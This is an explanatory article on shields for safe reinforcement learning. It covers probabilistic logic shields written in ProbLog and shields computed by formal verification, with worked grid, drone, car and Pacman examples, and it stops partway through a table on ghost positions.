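# Probabilistic logic shields for safe reinforcement learning

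## Reinforcement learning, unsafe exploration and shields

A probabilistic logic shield is a safety component for a system that learns by trial and error. It holds a small program of hand-written rules, such as "accelerating towards an obstacle usually causes a crash", and takes in sensor readings that give the probability of each hazard nearby. It uses both to estimate how safe each available action is, then lowers the learner's probability of choosing the less safe ones. Wen-Chi Yang, Giuseppe Marra, Gavin Rens and Luc De Raedt introduced the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) as a softer alternative to shields that sort actions into safe and unsafe and forbid the unsafe ones.

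### An agent near a fire

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that makes decisions) acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. In Stars, one of the test games that Yang and colleagues built, the agent moves on a 15 by 15 grid with stars in some cells and fires that never move in others. At each step it can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. Every action gives a reward of -0.1, and every star gives 1. Finding the last star gives 10 and ends the episode, which is one run of the game. The episode also ends if the agent walks into a fire, which gives no reward, or reaches 200 steps.

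The state is the situation in which the agent must choose an action. In Stars, it is a small greyscale image of the grid, with no labels showing which pixels are fires.

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of such a problem. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The transition probability T(s, a, s′) is the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. In the easier version of Stars, "up" always moves the agent up, while in the harder version it does so with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves the agent into the cell on its left or its right, with probability 0.05 each. An agent that chooses "up" with a fire on its right therefore has a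 5% chance of ending in the fire.

The return is the total reward that the agent collects in an episode. If it reaches its first star on the fifth step, the star adds 1 and the step penalties subtract 0.5, so its return so far is 0.5. Learning algorithms usually maximise a discounted return, in which a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ to the power t. With γ at 0.9, the discounted return for the same five steps is about 0.25, because the star's reward is discounted more than the earlier penalties.

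The agent learns a policy, written π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking each action a in each state s. Here, a neural network with adjustable parameters θ computes the policy. An untrained network might give each of the five actions a probability of 0.2, so an agent in a cell with a fire to its right would walk into the fire one time in five.

### Learning by policy gradient

Many algorithms improve the policy by estimating which small change to θ would raise the expected return J(θ), making that change, and repeating. The estimate is the policy gradient. The general form that Yang and colleagues use amounts to this:

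$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Psi_0\, g_0 + \Psi_1\, g_1 + \Psi_2\, g_2 + \dots\big], \qquad g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The term with the logarithm, g_t, is the direction to move the parameters to make the action taken at step t more likely in that state. Ψ_t estimates how well things went after that action, and it sets the size and sign of the update. A common choice for Ψ_t is the advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average from the same state. The expectation on the left averages over episodes the agent plays with its current policy.

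If the agent moves right and enters the fire, it loses all the stars it might still have collected, so the advantage is negative and the update makes "right" less likely in that state. But the agent has to walk into a fire to learn this, because until then nothing in its experience distinguishes a fire from an empty cell.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO is a policy-gradient method that makes several passes over each batch of experience instead of using each sample once. To keep these repeated updates from damaging the policy, it divides each action's new probability by its old one and removes any gain from moving this ratio outside a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. Yang and colleagues trained all their agents, shielded or not, with PPO, so the differences in their results come mainly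 from the safety mechanisms.

### Why training itself does harm

Most of the successes of reinforcement learning come from simulators, where an agent's mistakes do no harm. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), expected training to move into the real world, along with the mistakes agents make while learning, because some things, especially human behaviour, are hard to simulate well enough. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a factory robot arm that may flail at random early in training, because it has not yet learned what to do, and hit someone working beside it.

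Researchers call this the safe exploration problem. It partly remains after exploration stops. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent acting on its best current knowledge may still choose an unsafe action. But the early phase is the hardest to make safe. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) describe violations as unavoidable when the safety cost is unknown in advance and the agent rarely receives a signal of it.

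Testing only the finished policy is therefore not enough, because an agent that learns to avoid every fire may have burnt a thousand times during training. Ray and colleagues argue for measures that cover everything the agent did in training, and propose the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred divided by the total number of steps taken. They acknowledge that a run that alternates between very safe and very unsafe behaviour can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

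Yang and colleagues count violations over all 600,000 steps of training. A violation is an actual breach in the environment, regardless of what the shield estimated beforehand. For Stars, they scaled the totals to a range of 0 to 15,000, which gives some idea of how often an agent can walk into a fire during training.

### Penalties, cost limits and shields

An obvious way to discourage unsafe actions is to penalize them in the reward, for example by subtracting five points for every fire. This needs no new algorithm, but someone has to choose the size of the penalty. OpenAI illustrates the difficulty with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. If the fine is too severe, Ray and colleagues warn, the agent may learn nothing. No one can check beforehand which fine produces the desired level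 of safety. A penalty also does not prevent the first accidents, but only makes the agent learn more from them.

Measurements in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) show both faults. The agents cross a simulated town to reach a goal worth a reward of 1, and must keep away from pedestrians and, on the larger of two maps, a military zone. Penalties ranged from 0.1 to 1 per violation. On the larger map, an agent with no penalty learned to reach the goal, but even the smallest penalty left the agent with a return of zero. The best return there implies a route of roughly a hundred steps, so an agent meets the penalties long before it meets the reward, which is probably why the penalized agent stopped trying to reach the goal. It still committed about 140 violations during training. On the smaller map, the penalties did not stop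 the agent from learning, but they didn't make it much safer.

A second approach keeps safety out of the reward. The designer defines a separate cost, typically 1 for each unsafe step, and sets a limit d on how much of it the policy may incur on average:

$$\max_{\pi} \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

J_r is the expected return and J_c the expected total cost. A common way to solve this problem is the Lagrangian method, which turns the cost back into a penalty but adjusts the penalty's weight during training, raising it while the cost exceeds d and lowering it when the cost falls below d. The designer now picks an acceptable collision rate instead of a penalty weight.

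This improves how safety is specified more than how the agent behaves while learning, because the penalty weight rises only after costs have occurred. Ray and colleagues tested PPO with a Lagrangian penalty on 18 simulated robot tasks and scaled the results so that plain PPO scored 1. By the end of training, the agents exceeded the cost limit by 0.026, close to full compliance. However, their cost rate averaged over all of training was 0.245, part of it within the permitted limit, and their return was 0.24. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, from the documentation of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, also reports that the size of the constraint violation often oscillates strongly under this method.

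Even a limit of zero does not mean zero violations. Ascari and colleagues tried that setting too, with different step sizes for adjusting the weight:

| Setting | Larger map: return | Larger map: violations | Smaller map: return | Smaller map: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.1 | 0.000 | 140 | 0.716 | 112 |
| Penalty of 0.9 | 0.000 | 147 | 0.702 | 94 |
| Cost limit of zero, slow adjustment | 0.607 | 817 | 0.741 | 88 |
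| Cost limit of zero, fast adjustment | 0.000 | 206 | 0.703 | 86 |

The figures are averages over five training runs for the penalties and three for the cost limits, so small differences mean little. Slow and fast adjustment differed substantially on the larger map. The agent learned the task with slow adjustment but broke the rules 817 times, while with fast adjustment it broke them 206 times and learned nothing useful.

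Another objection, from Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), is that a limit on expected cost treats rare, severe events like frequent, mild ones. For example, one unsafe step in every episode has the same expected cost as a hundred consecutive unsafe steps in one of every hundred episodes, but few people would call these equally dangerous.

A shield intervenes earlier than either of these. It sits between the agent and its environment and changes which actions the agent may take, or how likely it is to take them. The designer supplies the safety knowledge, so the shield works from the first step and the agent doesn't have to learn from accidents. If a sensor in Stars detects a fire on the right, a shield can suppress "right" for an agent that has never moved into a fire. Blocking shields, which designers usually compute by formal verification, can guarantee that the agent never enters a forbidden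 state, as long as the model they rely on is correct.

Könighofer and colleagues write that a shield can keep an agent out of every state marked "collision", but it cannot make a vision system recognise an object or protect against a state that the model wrongly lists as harmless. A restrictive shield may also slow learning by closing off parts of the environment that the agent would have benefited from exploring.

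A probabilistic logic shield adjusts its response to the level of risk, but it doesn't guarantee safety. In *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper*, a 2023 article for the news site AIhub, Yang argues that a car should brake harder when it is 90% sure of a pedestrian than when it is 10% sure. A blocking shield has to round both figures to yes or no, while a probabilistic logic shield uses the probabilities directly. It usually leaves some chance that a risky action will be taken, so it reduces violations without ruling them out.

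### From 2023 to 2026

Research on shields for reinforcement learning began around 2018. The probabilistic logic shield appeared in a preprint in March 2023. Three of its four inventors, Yang, Marra and De Raedt, were then at KU Leuven in Belgium, and De Raedt also held a post at Örebro University in Sweden. They wrote their safety rules in ProbLog, a KU Leuven programming language that attaches probabilities to logical statements. The paper appeared in August 2023 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) and won one of three distinguished paper awards, according to AIhub's list of the winners (2023).

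Probabilistic logic shields are appealing partly because the designer needs to know little about the environment. Earlier shields generally needed a model of the whole environment, including transition probabilities, whereas these need only the part relevant to safety, namely where the hazards are and which actions lead into them.

In 2025, the demonstration paper *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning* applied the method to MiniHack, a toolkit for building dungeon games, and provided code that lets others define their own shielded agents. The most recent paper (Ascari et al., 2026), again co-authored by Marra and De Raedt, applies the same reweighting to options, which are behaviours of several steps, such as driving to the next crossing. This version learns from experience how safe each option is.

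One open question is how far the method's results depend on accurate rules and sensors. The shield uses its safety program's estimate of the probability that an action is safe, here called action safety. Violations depend on true safety, the probability that the action is safe in the environment itself, and the two can differ. Yang and colleagues used sensors that were more than 99% accurate, and wrote that the relation between the safety model and the real environment needed further investigation. Three years later, Ascari and colleagues still assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors.

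The other problem is scale. The basic shield considers only the next step, but many dangers take longer to develop. When Yang and colleagues extended the horizon from one step to four, the number of sensors rose from 4 to 40, and the time to evaluate the safety program rose from 0.01 seconds to 27 seconds. Options are a way to avoid this extra computation, though Ascari and colleagues have so far tested them in only one simulator, on two maps, with four options they wrote by hand.

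## Shields computed by formal verification

Formal verification uses a mathematical model of a system to prove that the system obeys a rule. Blocking shields use it to determine, before training starts, which actions are acceptable in each state. An algorithm works this out from a designer's description of what must never happen and what the environment can do. The standard construction comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues.

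### A game against the environment

The designer first writes a safety rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, in which G means "always" and X means "at the next step". Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank whose valve wears out if it switches too often. Once closed, it must stay closed for at least three seconds:

$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{closed}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{closed} \wedge XXX\,\text{closed})\big)$$

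In words, whenever the valve is open now and closed a second later, it is also closed for the two seconds after that.

The designer also supplies an abstraction, which is a simplified model of what the environment might do after each action. In the tank's abstraction, an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and 0 to 1 litres a second flow out. The abstraction contains no probabilities. It may include events that never happen, but it must include every event that can happen.

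An algorithm combines the rule and the abstraction into a game. At each step, the environment picks any event that the abstraction permits and the agent picks an action. The agent loses as soon as play breaks the rule. Real environments are rarely adversarial, but an agent that can win against an adversary is safe whichever permitted events occur.

Solving the game means finding the winning region, which is the set of all states from which the agent can ensure that it never loses. The usual method works backwards from the unsafe states, as a simplified version of the drone example in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows. A drone flies over a grid with columns 1 to 4 and rows A (south) to D (north). Buildings fill column 4 in rows A, B and C. The drone can move north or east, but when it moves north, the wind may push it northeast. Once the drone reaches row D, it has passed the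 buildings and the flight ends.

The algorithm starts with a list of the unsafe cells: 4A, 4B and 4C. It then adds every cell where each available action could lead to a cell already on the list, and labels these cells dangerous.

- Round 1 adds 3A and 3B. From either cell, moving east hits a building, and so does moving north if the wind blows. Cell 3C stays off the list because moving north from there always leads to row D.
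- Round 2 adds 2A. Moving east leads to 3A, and moving north may lead to 3B.
- Round 3 adds nothing, so the algorithm stops.

The shield then permits an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in the winning region:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row D | flight ends | flight ends | flight ends | flight ends |
| Row C | north, east | north, east | north | building |
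| Row B | north, east | north | dangerous | building |
| Row A | north | dangerous | dangerous | building |

The shield blocks "east" in cell 1A, although the nearest building is three columns away. The move would take the drone to 2A, and from there the wind could carry it to 3B and then into the building at 4C. A drone that starts in the winning region always has at least one permitted action and never crashes.

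The water tank needs a larger game because its rule depends on the past as well as the present. Each state records the water level and how long ago the valve switched, which gives 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the valve from being opened when the tank holds more than 93 litres. From 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would fill the 100-litre tank.

A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions, or let it choose freely and replace any forbidden choice. For both designs, Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks the rule as long as the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, a violation could follow no matter what the agent did next.

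Computing these shields took two seconds or less for the grid worlds, a simulated car and the tank. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed. However, the shields relied on nearly ideal information. The abstractions of the grid worlds were exact. In the Atari game Seaquest, the agent steers a submarine using only the screen image. The shield took the submarine's depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator.

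### Adding probabilities

This kind of game treats a one-in-a-million accident the same as a certain one. If every action carries some tiny risk, the winning region is empty and the shield can't permit any action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore replaces the worst case with probabilities.

One of their tests was the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the agent collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. They observed the ghosts in small mazes, counted how often each moved in each direction, and turned the counts into probabilities. They left the dots and the score out of the model because these don't affect whether a ghost catches Pac-Man. For one maze, this reduced the model from about 10^50 states to 10^12.

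A model checker, a program that computes such probabilities from a model, then finds the risk of each action. The risk r_h(s, a) is the lowest achievable probability of reaching a bad state within h steps when the agent starts with action a in state s. It follows from a recursion:

$$r_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, v_{h-1}(s'), \qquad v_h(s) = \min_a r_h(s,a)$$

Here v is 1 in every bad state, and v_0 is 0 in every other state. Because of the minimum, the calculation assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible after its first action.

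The shield compares each action with the safest one available and permits action a if

$$\delta \cdot r_h(s,a) \;\le\; \min_b r_h(s,b)$$

The designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. At 1, only the safest actions remain, and at 0 the shield blocks nothing. At 0.5, it permits any action that is at most twice as risky as the safest. For a car with three possible actions, that gives:

| Risk of braking | Risk of coasting | Risk of accelerating | Permitted at δ = 0.5 |
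|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.20 | braking, coasting |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 | braking, coasting |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.20 | braking |

A relative threshold always leaves the agent at least one action, even when every action is risky. But it permits a 60% risk of a crash when the safest alternative carries a 40% risk. When a risk-free action exists, it blocks even a one-in-a-thousand risk unless δ = 0.

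Jansen and colleagues used a horizon of ten steps. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts in a larger maze, the share rose only from 1% to 7%. With four ghosts in the largest maze, the agent won no games with or without the shield, although its average score improved from -129 to 340. The ten-step horizon was too short to keep the ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man. Even with this horizon, the largest maze required 269,426 runs of the model checker, which took about five and a half hours on one processor core.

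A longer horizon would take more computation and might not be more reliable, since errors in the learned model of the ghosts accumulate with each step. Over an unlimited horizon, the probability of a violation is often 1 whatever the agent does, so it cannot be used to compare actions.

### Hazards in images and hidden states

All these shields require the state as input, or at least the part that matters for safety, but a robot with a camera receives only pixels. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues built VSRL, a blocking shield for this case, in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Before the agent starts learning, they train an object detector, a neural network that locates hazards in an image. This takes little labelled data, because they make the training images by pasting a single picture of each hazard onto a background in many positions and orientations.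 The agent still learns from the whole image, so its rewards can depend on objects that the detector isn't trained to locate.

The safety check uses the positions that the detector reports. KeYmaera X, a program that proves theorems about continuous motion, verifies the check in advance. For a vehicle approaching a fixed obstacle, the check amounts to this:

$$d - \varepsilon \;>\; vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v + aT)^2}{2B}$$

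Here d is the measured distance to the obstacle, and ε is an allowance for the detector's error. The vehicle's speed is v, its proposed acceleration is a, the time until its next decision is T, and it can brake with deceleration B. The right-hand side is the distance the vehicle covers before its next decision plus the distance it then needs to stop.

Suppose a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second decides once a second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20 metres to stop if it coasts until its next decision, and 25.4 metres if it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. With a measured distance of 24 metres and an error allowance of 1 metre, VSRL permits coasting and blocks acceleration. When the agent picks a blocked action, VSRL substitutes a permitted one at random.

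Hunt and colleagues prove that an agent under this shield never reaches an unsafe state, and it reached none in their four test environments. The proof assumes that the model of motion covers everything that can happen, that the agent starts in a safe state, and that a safe action is always available from then on. It also assumes that the detector places every hazard within ε of its true position in every image. Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions mild, but the last is hard for a neural network to meet. If the detector misses an obstacle even once, the proof no longer applies. Like other blocking shields, VSRL cannot use a detector's uncertainty.

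In other settings, the agent's observations don't determine the state, so even a perfect detector would not be enough. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022), the shield tracks all the states the agent might be in, given its past actions and observations. This set of states is called the belief support. Suppose the drone from the earlier example is in fog and cannot tell whether it is in cell 1A or 1B. Moving east is safe from 1B but not from 1A, so the shield permits only "north".

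In general, the shield permits an action only if, for each list of states that could result, a single strategy is safe from every state on the list. A list can fail this test even when each state on it is safe on its own, because the agent may need a different action in each.

The shield can update the list using only the set of possible transitions, without their probabilities. The algorithm for finding the winning region comes from *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020). A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the whole state. Finding the complete winning region can take exponential time, so the algorithm finds a large part of it instead. The shield may therefore block some safe actions.

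The shields that Carr and colleagues compute also keep the agent out of dead ends, from which it could no longer reach its goal. An agent that keeps trying every permitted action will eventually reach the goal, though there is no limit on how long this takes. This guarantee requires the model to contain exactly the transitions that are possible in the environment. If the shield only has to avoid bad states, extra transitions are harmless, but a missing one can still lead to a violation. Carr and colleagues also gave some unshielded agents the list of possible states, which helped them learn, but they still made unsafe choices.

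### What a limit on risk can guarantee

When some risk is unavoidable, a natural aim is to keep the total probability of a violation within a limit, such as 0.1. Checking each action separately doesn't achieve this. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with four steps, where at each step action A is harmless and action B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. A common rule permits an action if the agent could still stay within the limit by acting as safely as possible afterwards. The rule permits B at every step, because the agent could always switch to A. An agent that takes B all four times reaches a bad state with probability 1 - 0.9⁴, or about 0.34.

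The overview adopts this rule anyway, because shields that track past risks tend to be restrictive and hard to compute. Its test gives some support for tolerating risk. A simulated drone had to deliver a package in wind that blew it off course 5% of the time, under shields with risk limits of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 over the next 20 steps. Lower limits led to fewer violations. But with either nonzero limit, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than it did without a shield or with a limit of zero, which forced it to fly all the way round the buildings.

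In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall add a number to the state that acts as a budget for the risk the agent may still take. In the four-step example, the budget starts at 0.1. Taking A at the first step leaves the budget unchanged, while taking B uses all of it, so the agent can only take A afterwards. The shield allows only mixtures of actions whose risk fits within the budget. Every policy that bases its choices on the extended state therefore stays within the overall risk limit, and the best of these policies earns close to the highest reward that any safe policy could.

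Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that such a guarantee has a drawback. Suppose a drone flies to one of two towns, chosen at random with equal probability. Each town has a safe route and a route that always ends in a crash, and the probability of a crash must not exceed 0.5. A policy that takes the deadly route in either one of the towns but not the other is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always crashes.

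When the drone is in the northern town, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the southern one. Blocking the deadly route in either town interferes with a policy that meets the limit, but blocking it in neither lets through a policy that crashes every time. Heck and colleagues prove more generally that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can both keep every policy within the limit and leave alone every policy that already meets it. A shield can do both only when the limit is zero, as the one by Alshiekh and colleagues does. The relative threshold of Jansen and colleagues guarantees neither, and it can permit choices that no safe policy would make.

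As a compromise, Heck and colleagues propose shields that keep every permitted policy within the limit and could not permit any further policy without breaking it. In the example, such a shield could allow the deadly route in one town and block it in the other. They approach this ideal step by step. The shield starts by permitting only the safest actions and records the actions the agent would otherwise have taken. After each episode, it adds these actions one at a time, provided that the total risk stays within the limit. If it added them during the episode, it would permit the deadly route in whichever town the drone reached, and the drone would always crash.

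They tested this on a simulated drone delivery with a limit of 0.2, using an agent trained only for reward. The figures for three shields show how safety trades off against freedom of action:

| Shield | Probability of a crash | Share of actions permitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 100% |
| Permits only the safest actions | 0.000 | 21% |
| Permits actions within a fixed difference of the safest | 0.240 | 100% |
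| Built up between episodes | 0.160 | 54% |

The third row is a variant of the relative threshold that compares risks by subtraction instead of by ratio. It compared more favorably in another drone task with a much larger model, where it permitted 92% of the agent's actions, against 73% for the shield built up between episodes, and kept the risk at 0.139. But its design doesn't guarantee a low risk. In a power-management task with a limit of 0.01, it blocked no actions and left the risk at 0.479.

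The shield built up between episodes was fast enough in these tests, handling at least 700 decisions a second even for a model with 87,000 states. However, Heck and colleagues assume that the designer knows every transition probability exactly, which is rarely true outside a simulator.

Two other papers relax this assumption by giving each transition a range of probabilities. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the least favourable probabilities in each range to compute the risk of an action, for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also computes its shield from a learned model with such ranges. Neither method accounts for the risks already taken when it evaluates an action, so repeated small risks can still add up.

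The table below sets out what the designer has to know for each method, and what the shield guarantees if that knowledge is correct.

| Method | What the designer must know | What the shield guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues | Every event that can follow each action; the safety-relevant part of the state | No violations, and no unnecessary blocking |
| Jansen and colleagues | The probabilities of safety-relevant events; the state | No action far riskier than the safest one over the next few steps, but no limit on total risk |
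| Hunt and colleagues (VSRL) | How the agent and the hazards can move; the detector's maximum error | No violations |
| Carr and colleagues | Which transitions are possible; what the agent can observe in each state | No violations, and the goal stays within reach |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | The probabilities of safety-relevant events; the state | Total risk within a chosen limit, with close to the best reward that the limit allows |
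| Heck and colleagues, shield built up between episodes | All transition probabilities; the state and the agent's action probabilities | Total risk within a chosen limit, with less blocking as experience accumulates |

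## Writing the safety rules as a probabilistic logic program

The designer of a blocking shield describes how the environment can change and an algorithm works out which actions to forbid, whereas the designer of a probabilistic logic shield writes down directly when an action leads to harm and how likely that is. Yang and colleagues write these rules in ProbLog, an extension of the programming language Prolog. A Prolog program is a collection of facts and rules, and running it checks whether a statement follows from them. ProbLog attaches probabilities to the facts and rules, so the result is the probability that the statement is true.

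### A safety program for a car

The running example in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* is a self-driving car that faces a red light and has another vehicle on its right. Both count as obstacles. With slightly longer names than in the paper, the car's safety program is:

```
% Action probabilities
0.5::act(accelerate); 0.2::act(right); 0.1::act(left);
0.1::act(brake); 0.1::act(nothing).

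% Sensor readings
0.8::obstacle(front).  0.5::obstacle(right).  0.2::obstacle(left).

% Rules
0.9::crash :- obstacle(front), act(accelerate).
0.4::crash :- obstacle(right), act(right).
0.4::crash :- obstacle(left), act(left).
safe :- not(crash).
```

The action probabilities are the base policy, which the agent would follow without a shield. These probabilities and the sensor readings change at every step, but the rules stay the same.

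Each sensor reading is a probabilistic fact, a statement with a probability in front of it. The first means there is an obstacle in front of the car with probability 0.8. In a rule, ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and". The first rule means that if there is an obstacle in front and the car accelerates, the car crashes with probability 0.9. The last rule means that the car is safe if it does not crash. It has no number, so it always holds.

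The action probabilities form an annotated disjunction, a list of alternatives, separated by semicolons, of which exactly one is true. If the actions were written as five separate facts, ProbLog would treat them as independent. The car could then accelerate and brake at the same time, and in 29% of cases it would take none of the five actions.

### Possible worlds

ProbLog defines probabilities through possible worlds. A possible world settles every uncertain fact in the program as either true or false. Since the facts are independent, the probability of a world w is a product:

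$$P(w) = \prod_{f_i \text{ true in } w} p_i \;\prod_{f_i \text{ false in } w} (1 - p_i)$$

Here p_i is the probability of fact f_i. A rule with a probability fits the same scheme, because ProbLog can replace the 0.9 with an extra condition in the rule, a fact that is true with probability 0.9. This fact represents all the other factors that determine whether the car hits the obstacle, such as the distance to it.

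Suppose the car accelerates. Only the obstacle in front and the extra fact now matter, which leaves four cases:

| Obstacle in front | Extra condition for a crash | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | true | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | crash |
| yes | false | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | safe |
| no | true | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | safe |
| no | false | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | safe |

A query is a statement whose probability the user wants to know. Its success probability is the sum of the probabilities of all worlds in which it is true. For an accelerating car, "safe" is true in three of the four cases, and their probabilities add up to 0.28.

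The complete program has 320 possible worlds, the product of five actions, eight combinations of obstacles and eight combinations of the rules' extra conditions. Longer programs have too many worlds to list, so ProbLog compiles these programs into a more compact form.

The assumption that the facts are independent can be wrong. For example, a lorry parked across the car's path may block both the front and the left, so the two obstacles appear together. The programmer can express this by adding a fact for the lorry and two rules that derive both obstacles from it.

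### Three queries

The calculation above took the action as given. In ProbLog, this is a conditional query, in which the user supplies evidence E and asks for the probability of a statement q:

$$P(q \mid E) = \frac{P(q \text{ and } E)}{P(E)}$$

The worlds in which the car accelerates and stays safe have a total probability of 0.14, and those in which it accelerates have a total of 0.5. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.28 again. The shield puts three such questions to the same program:

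| Quantity | Query | Answer for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Action safety | How likely is "safe", given that the car accelerates? | 0.14 / 0.5 = 0.28 |
| Policy safety | How likely is "safe", with the action left open? | 0.592 |
| Shielded policy | How likely is it that the car accelerates, given "safe"? | 0.14 / 0.592 ≈ 0.24 |

Policy safety is the average of the action safeties, weighted by the base policy's action probabilities. Turning left has an action safety of 1 - 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.92, turning right has 0.8, and braking and doing nothing each have 1. According to the article on AIhub, the policy safety is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.592.

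The third query computes the probability of each of the five actions, with safety as the evidence. The shielded agent chooses its action with these probabilities, so the car now accelerates about 24% of the time instead of 50%.

Doing nothing has a perfect score only because no rule mentions it. In ProbLog, a statement is false unless some fact or rule makes it true, so any danger the rule writer leaves out counts as impossible. A car already rolling towards the red light may well crash if it does nothing, but the program still gives this action a safety of 1.

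Other formalisms could answer the same queries. Yang and colleagues mention Bayesian networks, which represent dependencies between uncertain events as a graph. They chose ProbLog because it is a full programming language and because its answers are differentiable, meaning one can calculate how a small change in any input probability would affect the answers. With ProbLog, they can only handle a fixed list of actions, such as "turn left", and not continuous ones, such as a steering angle.

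### Where the probabilities come from

A game supplies only an image, so two neural networks compute the probabilities the program needs from that image. The policy network outputs the probability of each action, and a sensor network outputs the probability of each hazard. ProbLog's developers call a fact that gets its probability from a network a neural predicate. The programmer writes a placeholder for the probability, and the network fills it in at every step.

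The sensor network has four convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns in an image, and one output for each hazard fact in the program. For Stars and Pacman, Yang and colleagues trained it on 3,000 randomly generated images, each with 30 fires and 30 stars. For Car Racing they used 2,000 images. They chose these numbers to bring the accuracy above 99% on 100 further images. They froze the network before the agent started to learn, although in principle it could have kept learning alongside the policy, because ProbLog's answers are differentiable.

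They also ran each game with perfect sensors, whose readings are always correct and therefore always 0 or 1. The program is the same in both cases.

### Stars

The March 2023 preprint prints the safety programs for all three games. The one for Stars has four sensors, one for each cell next to the agent. It names cells by their position relative to the agent, so (0, 1) is the cell above and (1, 0) the cell on the right. Five facts list where each action leads. For example, "up" leads to (0, 1) and "stay" to (0, 0). A single rule then covers every way of getting burnt:

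```
crash :- act(A), xagent(A, X, Y), fire(X, Y).
```

Capital letters are variables that stand for any action or coordinate. The rule means that the agent crashes if it takes some action A, A leads to the cell (X, Y), and there is a fire in that cell.

Yang and colleagues give an example in which the sensors report a fire above with probability 0.6, on the right with 0.4, and below and on the left with 0.1 each. The program then gives these action safeties:

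| Up | Right | Down | Left | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

Staying put is always safe, because the fires do not move and no sensor fact places one in the agent's own cell.

The program looks only one step ahead, which is enough in this game as long as the agent goes where it intends to go. In the harder version of Stars, however, it slips sideways 10% of the time, and the printed program has no rule for slipping. If there is a fire on the right and nowhere else, "up" gets a safety of 1 although its true safety is 0.95. An annotated disjunction would correct this:

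```
0.9::xagent(up, 0, 1); 0.05::xagent(up, -1, 0); 0.05::xagent(up, 1, 0).
```

The rules printed for Pacman and Car Racing contain no probabilities either. The car example's rules include probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, but in the three games all the uncertainty comes from the sensors.

### Pacman

In Pacman, moving ghosts replace the fires, so checking only the neighbouring cells is not enough. The printed program has a two-step lookahead and 12 sensors, which cover every cell from which a ghost could reach the agent's current cell within two moves.

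The designers did not know how the ghosts choose their moves, so they assumed that a ghost can stay where it is or move to any neighbouring cell at each step. The program marks every cell a ghost could reach as dangerous. Alshiekh and colleagues use the same worst-case reasoning in their games against the environment. The program uses probabilities only for the ghosts' current positions.

The agent's own future is simpler. It takes the action under evaluation and then stands still for the second step:

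```
agent(2, X, Y) :- agent(1, X, Y).
```

Together, these assumptions reduce to a simple test. An action is unsafe if a ghost starts within two moves of the cell to which the action leads. For a ghost whose position is certain, the results are:

| Position of the ghost | Safe actions | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Two cells to the right | up, down, left | right, stay |
| One cell up and one to the right | down, left | up, right, stay |
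| Next cell to the right | none | all five |

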